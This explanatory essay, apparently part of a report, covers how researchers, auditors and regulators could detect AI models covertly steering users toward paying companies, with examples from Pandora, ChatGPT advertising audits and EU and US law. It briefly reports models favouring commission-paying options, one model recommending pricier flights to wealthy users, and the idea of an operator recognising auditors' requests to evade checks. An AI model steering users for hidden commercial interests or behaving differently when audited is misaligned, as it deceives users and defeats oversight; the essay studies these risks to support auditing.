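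Across ten changes to the advertising system, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on this work, traced the change to the quality of the advertisements that people had seen or clicked before. Google then cut advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that this was good for both users and the business. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) studied how LinkedIn members' behaviour changed over time with different advertising.

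Google identified users by cookies, small files in the browser that people can delete, so the method might have picked up some peculiarity of people who keep their cookies for months. Hohnhold and his co-authors consider this unlikely, since such a peculiarity wouldn't depend on the quality of the advertisements.

An equivalent experiment on an assistant would run for 26 weeks, with the commission for some users and without it for others, and then give everyone the same neutral version for perhaps eight weeks. If an 8-point difference between the groups vanishes in the first neutral week, the commission only tilted choices while it was in place. If 4 points remain after eight weeks, something about the users or their circumstances has changed. The difference could also turn negative, because people can learn to distrust a steered assistant, much as Google's users learned to ignore poor advertisements.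 If a third of the original difference persists, detecting it as reliably takes nine times as many people.

Stored memory complicates the neutral period, because an assistant that has recorded a preference for the paying airline will keep recommending it even without a commission. The redrawn comparison has the same problem, because the two groups' assistants would have different memories and so give different advice.

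One solution is to split each group at random for the neutral period. The operator leaves the assistant's memory unchanged for one half and restores the copy from before the study for the other. Suppose the previously steered users choose the airline 41% of the time with the current memory and 35% with the old one, while users who were never steered choose it 30% of the time with either. Then about 5 of the 11 extra points come from changes in the users and 6 from what the assistant stored. Restoring an old memory also makes the assistant less useful, because it loses facts such as a user's new job along with any airline preference, which is another reason to split the never-steered group in the same way.

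### Pandora's 21 months

Three months was long enough for many of Google's studies, but a larger experiment at the music service Pandora shows that it can be far too short (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The experiment randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising from June 2014 to April 2016. It combined three frequencies of interruption (3, 4 or 6 an hour) with three average lengths (1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements), making nine groups of about 1.8 million people each, plus a larger control group. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout.

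The groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour, because Pandora couldn't fill every slot. By the final month, each additional advertisement per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1%. Most of that drop came from people listening on fewer days or not at all, and less than a fifth came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora.

The effect kept growing until it levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A study lasting a month or two would have underestimated it by a factor of about three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users. Listening again took more than a year to settle, but paid subscriptions took less than six months. So even with one treatment and one service, different outcomes may need studies of different lengths.

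Pandora's listeners can hear the advertisements, and they still took a year to adjust to them. Covert steering is harder to notice, so there is little reason to assume its effects would settle sooner. The experiment is a precedent for how long a study should run, but it doesn't show how large a preference shift to expect, because it measured listening, and people can listen less without liking music less.

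The experiment also shows why random assignment is worth the effort. Goli and colleagues tried to estimate the same effects from ordinary differences in how much advertising people heard, using several standard statistical methods. Some of the estimates had the wrong sign, suggesting that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions when the experiment showed an increase. Researchers who compared heavy and light users of a commission-earning assistant could make the same kind of error. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) raises this problem with a four-week chatbot experiment. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the experiment did not randomise how much they used it, so heavier use may not have been the cause.

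### How many people, and for how long?

Few researchers have 35 million participants, but they may not need them if the shift builds up over time. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the effect size. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose the preferences of the steered and neutral groups drift apart by 0.02 standard deviations a week. The last column assumes that 2% of the remaining participants leave each week.

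| Length of study | Difference by the end (d) | People needed per group at the end | People to recruit per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.02 | 39,200 | 40,000 |
| 5 weeks | 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,740 |
| 13 weeks | 0.26 | 232 | 302 |
| 26 weeks | 0.52 | 58 | 98 |

If the drift is steady, making the study five times longer reduces the number of people needed by a factor of 25, because $d$ is squared. But Google's results suggest that the drift flattens, and in the three-week experiment on flattering chatbots, the effect appeared early and then stayed about the same. If the drift begins at about 0.02 a week but levels off at 0.1 in total, a 26-week study needs about 1,590 people per group, compared with 58 if the drift is steady. Nobody has measured whether a commission changes preferences, or how fast. A careful researcher would therefore plan for drift that flattens and measure preferences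 several times during the study.

Measuring everyone's preferences before the start also helps. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows how data from before an experiment reduce uncertainty when the same users stay in it. If people's preferences at the start and end have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the starting values removes 36% of the variance, and the number of people needed falls from 58 to 37. After six months the correlation may be weaker, which would make the reduction smaller.

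Recruiting extra people makes up for the number who leave, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if they differ from those who stay. Suppose steering moves 80% of users toward an airline by 0.5 standard deviations, and the other 20% notice it and quit. The remaining users show a shift of 0.5, but the average across everyone assigned to the steered group is at most 0.4, and lower if those who left now dislike the airline. Pandora could count a departed listener as zero hours of listening, which mattered because only about 41% of the listeners were active in the final month. Researchers can't fill in a departed user's opinion of an airline this way, so they have to pay people to answer the final survey even if they stopped using the assistant months earlier, and keep them in the group to which they were assigned.

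### What should the study measure?

Bookings made through the assistant aren't enough to show what a user prefers, because the assistant influences them. Even if the shift in bookings continues through the neutral period, it could come from frequent-flyer points or saved payment details rather than a changed preference, much as users of X kept following accounts that its algorithm had once led them to. Measuring several outcomes together would give a better idea of what changed.

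- Choices outside the assistant. Researchers can give participants a travel voucher to spend on a plain website that lists airlines in random order. Real money is at stake and the assistant isn't involved.
- Willingness to pay. Participants say how much extra they would pay to fly with one airline if both flights had the same times and conditions. A computer then draws a random price difference, and they get that airline at that price only if it is no higher than their answer. Overstating or understating the amount can only hurt them, so they have a reason to be honest. If the steered group would pay $18 more and the neutral group $6, the difference is $12 per ticket.
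- Options considered. Researchers can count how many airlines a person names without help, or how many they look at on the plain website. Someone who has forgotten that other airlines exist has been affected, even if they don't like the paying one any better.
- Views on the change. After the other measurements, researchers explain what the assistant was doing, ask whether the participant welcomes the result, and offer another choice. They can compare the answer with what the person said at the start about which changes they would want.

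*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* adds that researchers can ask whether users understood a recommendation's purpose, considered meaningful alternatives, and were able to decline or revise it. It also recommends stating beforehand which changes would count as harmful, and why. This matters here because users might have good reasons to choose an airline more often than before.

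In a trial of steering, the main measurement should come some weeks after the last steered conversation, because someone who has just read a recommendation may repeat it without having changed their mind. Shi and colleagues followed their short experiments on emotional support with a month-long one for this reason.

Frequent measurement can distort the results, because questions can affect the people who answer them. Asking someone every week what they think of an airline may make them think about it more than the assistant did. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), which asked users of language models to look back on advice they had received, acknowledges that its tool may have influenced how they behaved and reflected. To reduce this effect, researchers can hide questions about the airline among unrelated ones or survey a different random part of each group each time.

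Testing several outcomes also raises the chance of a false alarm. With four independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 19%. The researchers should therefore preregister one main outcome, preferably the choice users make outside the assistant.

### Early looks and new models

Researchers running a six-month study are also tempted to check the results as they come in and stop once the difference is significant. If they test at the usual 5% threshold after each of 20 equal batches of new data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 25%. A simple remedy is to plan three tests, say at weeks 5, 13 and 26, and require a p-value below 1.7% each time. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%, but the final test needs 77 people per group instead of 58.

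A group of 77 would almost certainly be too small to detect the 0.1 difference expected at week 5. The early looks are useful mainly for stopping the trial if steering does far more damage than expected. Stopping because no effect has appeared yet would be a mistake. According to *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), researchers at Microsoft use a quick test to check whether users are still adapting to a change, and usually recommend running the experiment longer if users are.

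The assistant is also likely to change within six months. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of long experiments, because when a company keeps improving a product, the experiment measures the combined effect of several versions. Suppose the operator switches at week 13 to a new model that ignores the commission, as GPT-6.1-sol nearly always ignored operators' goals in the tests of a concealed motive. The steering then lasts half as long as planned. If the shift stops at 0.26, the study needs 232 people per group, and a trial with 58 per group would probably not detect it.

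The cleanest solution is to keep the same model throughout, although the results may then describe an assistant that is no longer in use. Otherwise, the operator can update both groups on the same day to keep the comparison fair, and record the date. In both cases, a weekly paired test would show whether the commission still affects the advice. Without that test, a null result could mean either that steering doesn't change people or that nobody was being steered.

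### Rehearsing with simulated users

Simulated users can go through six months of conversations in far less time, and no real person is at risk. Two recent benchmarks show how detailed these simulated histories have become. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 15 months of activity across 16 apps for each of ten invented people, about 1,770 events per person. It tests memory systems at the end of every quarter on what the person owns, does and prefers at that point. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 2,000 conversations over three months for each invented person, and penalises assistants that use outdated information.

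Xie and Uddin both found memory failures that could be mistaken for steering in a trial. No system in Xie's tests both kept facts that were still true and replaced those that had changed, and the errors were concentrated in preferences. The models in Uddin's tests often reused information that was no longer valid. An assistant with this fault might keep recommending an airline the user had stopped liking, which would look like the operator's influence.

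A rehearsal could run two tests on simulated users. In the first, the users' tastes never change, and half of them get the assistant that earns commissions. If that assistant's memory fills up with claims that they love the airline that pays the commission, it is recording its own advice as their preference. In the second, the users' tastes drift by 0.02 standard deviations a week, and the planned analysis should detect this even after deleting the data of simulated users who "quit". Both tests need few resources and can catch mistakes that would ruin a real trial.

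Neither scripted records nor simulated users can show that steering changes people. In *DynamicMem*, every change in a preference has a scripted cause, such as a season or a life event, and the memory systems only read the record, so they can't influence the person. A language model playing the user could respond to advice, but how easily its answers shifted would depend on its training and instructions. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn that such simulations become less realistic over long periods, can turn people into stereotypes, and can't reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data.

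### Is it acceptable to steer people for research?

So a reliable answer requires studying real people, and researchers would have to influence some of them covertly for months. The best-known precedent is a Facebook study, published in 2014, that altered users' feeds to see whether happier or sadder posts would affect their moods. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* describes how the study provoked wide criticism of online experiments, particularly of how little consent they require from users.

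Full disclosure would solve the ethical problem but change what the study measures. People who know that their assistant favours one airline may resist it, as the political persuasion experiments suggest, and their responses then wouldn't show the effect of covert steering. Mitchell and colleagues point out that even people who know only that researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently. They also call for safeguards to prevent the model in an experiment from manipulating participants and putting them at further risk. A trial of covert steering can't fully meet that demand, because it tests the effects of manipulation.

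Researchers can limit the harm of covert steering by asking participants to agree beforehand that their assistant may at times favour certain companies. Participants wouldn't learn which companies or when, but they would get a full explanation at the end. Researchers can also restrict the steering to cheap products of similar quality and exclude health, credit and other areas where it could cause serious harm. If a favoured product never costs more than $5 extra, the four additional choices in 26 weeks cost a participant at most $20, which the researchers can refund. Mitchell and colleagues favour "dynamic consent", which lets people reconsider as a study goes on, over a single form signed at the start. Reminders would probably make participants more suspicious, but without them a six-month study relies on consent that people may hardly remember giving.

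A refund doesn't undo a preference shift. The participants may still prefer the airline after the explanation, in which case the study has changed them in a way they didn't choose. Researchers can at least delete the memory entries that the steering produced and check on the participants again some months later.

An operator that already earns commissions can randomly remove the commission information for some users instead of adding it for others. This is much better because it gives the same comparison without exposing anyone to more steering than they would have had anyway. It doesn't excuse the steering of everyone else, and if early results show harm, the operator has no good reason to wait 26 weeks before ending the steering. The operator could also learn from the results which users are easiest to change, so an independent board should decide in advance who may see them and what happens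 if the preferences do diverge.

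## What can users, outside auditors and operators each check?

Only the operator can run a trial like that, because nobody else can remove the commission for some users and keep it for others. A user sees only their own history. An outside auditor may have test accounts or conversations that volunteers have donated. The table shows how fully each party can answer the four questions from the Lisbon example and a fifth about preference shifts.

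| Question | A user | An outside auditor | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the advice change if the operator's interest changed? | Can't tell | Sometimes, by comparing advice before and after a deal | Yes, with a paired test |
| Is the interest disclosed? | Sees only what the operator chose to disclose | Can spot missing disclosures, if the deal is known | Yes |
| Do the reasons support the advice? | Yes, where the facts are easy to look up | Yes, across many replies | Yes, including for options the search removed |
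| Would the user endorse the influence? | Only after learning of it | Only by informing volunteers and asking them | Only by informing users and asking them |
| Did the advice change what the user wants? | Can't tell | May see a change, but rarely its cause | Yes, with a long randomised trial |

An operator has little reason to search for steering that earns it money, even though it seems best placed to find it. If it does search, outsiders have little reason to trust the result. An operator that didn't train the model also can't examine the training.

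### What one user can do

A user can look up a rival's price or ask for a comparison table before asking for a recommendation. In tests by Maier and colleagues, asking for the table first nearly eliminated recommendations of an overpriced flight. In ChatGPT, a user can repeat a question in an unpersonalised temporary chat to see how stored memory affects the answer.

Repeating a question once in an unpersonalised chat proves little about whether memory affected the original answer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* examined 1,536 responses to product questions and found that the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. Suppose ChatGPT names one hotel chain in 7 of 10 ordinary chats and in 3 of 10 unpersonalised ones. Even if memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. Users can't detect this variation from ChatGPT's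 tone. It expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini.

### Who sees advertisements on ChatGPT

Auditors can ask far more questions than one user can by creating test accounts. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. The three had carried out the underlying audit with Ro Encarnación and published it in August. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. It used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers.

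Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to get advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. If that pattern holds across the income range, an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer has about 0.36 times the odds (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times). Because 0.98 is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

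The audit couldn't explain the income pattern. Advertisers may have aimed at poorer users, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. The audit doesn't show that OpenAI deliberately targets people with low incomes.

The audit found about 28 advertisements per 1,000 conversations, but that rate depends heavily on the questions asked. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports advertisements for 25.94% of 50,006 commercial keywords, and notes that the same query can produce an advertisement in one session and none in the next.

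The audit also couldn't show whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers. The researchers found that the advertisements were clearly separated from the response text, but the advertisements would look just as separate if OpenAI had trained the model to favour its advertisers.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI says that advertisements never influence ChatGPT's answers, a principle it calls answer independence. It published this principle in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), three weeks before it began testing advertisements. According to the help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, advertisers can't shape or rank its responses, and ChatGPT can't see the advertisements by default.

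If that description is right, it rules out the effect in the drug experiment, where the advertisement was in the model's prompt. The exception is when a user selects "Ask ChatGPT" on an advertisement, which shows it to the model. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence those replies either, but the model does read the advertiser's text.

Information also flows from the conversation to the advertising system, which considers the current chat and, if the user has turned on personalisation, can draw on past chats and memory. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes the relevance-weighted auction in which advertisers bid. Some conversations are therefore presumably worth more to OpenAI than others, so a model could serve the company by turning vague questions into shopping questions without favouring any advertiser. OpenAI promises not to optimise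 for time spent and to put trust ahead of revenue. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust the answers if a company trained its model to generate advertising revenue. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the replies alone whether it has trained its model that way.

OpenAI reported in March that ads in ChatGPT had not affected its measures of consumer trust (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Like satisfaction ratings, this is weak evidence of independence. The promise also covers only advertising. A fee on purchases, like the one Meta plans for Muse, would be a separate financial interest.

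Auditors need to date their findings because policies change. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four changes to OpenAI's advertising rules between March and August, although the policy of keeping answers independent of ads has stayed in place throughout.

In one outside test, the advertising company Floodlight ran 550 queries and compared advertisements with ChatGPT's answers. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram published Floodlight's report under the headline *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising*. That is reassuring about crude favouritism, but 84% of the queries returned no advertisement, which leaves about 88 to compare. Brands that ChatGPT seldom recommends may also have the most reason to advertise, so their share of recommendations could have doubled and still be small.

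Outsiders can run a better test because they can buy advertisements. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) placed two to learn how the system works. An auditor could recruit 40 small merchants, randomly choose 20 to advertise for a month, and ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions throughout. If the advertisers' share of recommendations rose and the other merchants' did not, OpenAI's promise would be in doubt. If neither changed, that would be good evidence that the promise holds for small advertisers, but not that it holds for a company that spends millions.

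### What test accounts miss

Test accounts have artificial histories. If every account in the ChatGPT audit used every prompt, each account asked the same question about four times. Real users mention a divorce in March and a new job in June, connect their email, and act on some of the advice. An assistant that adapts to such details may treat real users quite differently from a scripted account.

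Financial details alone can change what an assistant recommends. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University on 13 models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, recommended flights to fictional wealthy users that cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to low-income ones. An auditor whose accounts contain no financial information would miss this difference.

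Test accounts also have no history as customers. Cox found that advertisers can upload customers' email addresses and phone numbers to reach those people on ChatGPT. Advertisers need at least 25,000 matched users to target a list, and an email address that an auditor created last week probably isn't on any such list. They can use shorter lists only to exclude people, so in principle an advertiser could hide its advertisements from known auditors.

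Good audit design fixes some of these problems. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, ran each setting on two accounts with the same name, age and behaviour to see how much the results varied by chance. Auditors can also build up an account's history over months around a consistent life, although they still have to invent that life.

### What data donation costs

Donated conversations contain real histories, so an auditor can check whether advice fits what the user said months earlier. Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's memory, for example, relied on the records of 80 volunteers. But donated conversations don't include the operator's instructions or the options the search discarded, and an auditor can't tell from them what the assistant would have said without the commission.

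The privacy risk is high because people tell assistants about their health, debts and marriages. They also mention partners, children and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Deleting names helps little when other details identify someone. Even a list of the advertisements a person saw may be revealing. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) examines the risk that language models could use such data to profile people.

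Volunteers may also differ from other users in how often the assistant steers them. Suppose 10% of users have confided money troubles, and an assistant steers them in 30% of its replies, compared with 5% for everyone else. The average across all users is 7.5%. If people with money troubles are only a quarter as likely to donate their chats, they make up 2.7% of donors, and the average among donors is 5.7%. An auditor can correct for this by giving those donors more weight, but 500 volunteers would include only about 14 of them, too few for a precise estimate. Letting donors remove sensitive chats protects them but widens the gap between the donors' average and the true one.

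A program on the user's own device could analyse the conversations and send the auditor only totals. That protects privacy much better, but programs light enough to run there can miss a lot, as the advertisement detectors did, and the auditor can't read the flagged replies to find the errors.

Another approach combines real histories with controlled questions. Volunteers could let a browser extension put the same 20 questions to their own assistants, once with memory and once without. The auditor would receive 20 pairs of answers from each person but would not see the rest of their chats. The answers could still reveal private details, and the assistant might save the questions to its memory.

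### What the law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI in the EU since February 2, 2025. It applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if no one intended these effects. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

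The harm threshold probably excludes most of the steering discussed so far, since overpaying $90 for a flight is hardly significant harm. But under the Act's preamble, harm can also accumulate, so an extra $90 on each of 40 purchases a year, or $3,600 in total, might qualify for someone with little money. Article 5(1)(b) applies the same threshold to its ban on exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation, but a fear of cancelled flights would not normally count as a vulnerability.

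The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits secret commissions better. It forbids traders to show search results without clearly disclosing payments for a higher ranking, whatever technology produces the ranking, and nobody has to prove harm. According to the preamble of the 2019 directive that added this rule, a higher commission counts as payment if it leads to a higher position. An assistant's list of hotels seems to qualify as search results, but a single unrequested suggestion might not.

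The Digital Services Act is a poorer fit. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and disseminates it to the public, which a private conversation with an assistant doesn't do. Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

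Article 40 gives approved researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks, but only at platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission was then assessing whether to designate it. A designated search engine must give researchers this access and keep a public archive of advertisements, but Article 25 doesn't apply to it because that article covers only platforms.

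The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission has been preparing to address dark patterns and other problems in online consumer law, could fill some of these gaps. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text before it could become law.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely both to mislead reasonable consumers and to affect their choices. The standard doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover an assistant that calls a flight the best choice when it picked the flight because of a sales commission. In 2020, LendEDU, a website that allegedly sold places in its supposedly objective rankings of financial products,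 paid $350,000 to settle a similar FTC case.

Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, endorsers should disclose a connection with a seller if people wouldn't expect it and it might affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law, not binding rules. It is unclear whether an assistant's recommendation is an endorsement or the operator's own claim, but a hidden payment can be deceptive in either case.

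A false promise about one's own product can be deceptive too. OpenAI has publicly stated that advertisements don't influence answers, which is a specific claim the FTC can investigate if evidence against it appears. The FTC can also compel companies to hand over information that no outside auditor could get. In September 2025, for instance, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement.

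### Making steering easier to check

The register of operators' commercial goals that Jiang and colleagues propose could give auditors the dates they need to compare advice before and after a deal. Meta's archive of advertisements shows that public records are useful but limited. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) used the archive to examine how Meta was meeting the terms of a settlement. Meta reports the age, gender and region of the people an advertisement reaches but not their race, so the auditors had to build audiences in which a person's region revealed their race.

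Companies can fairly object that commission rates are trade secrets. The register could name the payers and leave out the amounts, because the amounts had no consistent effect on many of the models Wu and colleagues tested. A register would still miss an interest that entered through training or through someone else's software. *Ads for Agents* (2026), for example, measured advertising in the outside tools that AI agents connect to.

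Retained logs would let someone reconstruct a disputed reply. They would have to include the instructions, the model version, the options retrieved and the assistant's memory at that moment. If each record takes 100 kilobytes, an assistant that answers a billion requests a day fills 100 terabytes daily. Keeping a random one in 1,000 reduces this to 0.1 terabytes, or a million records a day. That is plenty for measuring average steering, but it wouldn't help most people with a complaint, because the reply they dispute probably wasn't kept.

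Privacy is the stronger objection to logs. If a company keeps a user's deleted chat about an illness for auditors, hackers could steal it and courts could demand it. In 2025 a US court temporarily ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted chats as evidence in a copyright case, and OpenAI opposed the order on privacy grounds. Short retention periods and a right to opt out would help, though people who opt out would bias the sample in the same way as people who don't donate their data. The AI Act will require logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, which don't normally include shopping assistants.

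With independent replay, an auditor runs paired tests on the operator's system and sees only the recommendations, so the operator can keep its instructions secret. Measuring a difference to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 8,800 runs, which would cost $440 at 5 cents each. For an agent that searches many shops, even $1 per run would bring the total to only $8,800, which is little for a company with millions of users. Keeping old models available to run would probably cost more.

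An operator could cheat by recognising the auditor's requests and answering them honestly, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. To make that harder, the auditor could replay requests drawn at random from retained logs and check that the new answers match the originals as often as repeated answers to the same request normally match each other. Replay therefore works best with at least a small sample of logs, whose use requires the consent of the users involved or careful removal of their personal details.

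A duty of loyalty would change what the operator is allowed to do. American investment advisers already owe their clients one, and must eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. For assistants, it could cover skewed search results, biased training and even open nagging, without anyone having to classify the technique. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 to a similar proposal for online platforms, partly because company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users'. It is also hard to say what loyalty requires of a free assistant that depends on advertising. A court would still need evidence that the commission changed the advice, so the duty would be much easier to enforce if the law also required replay.
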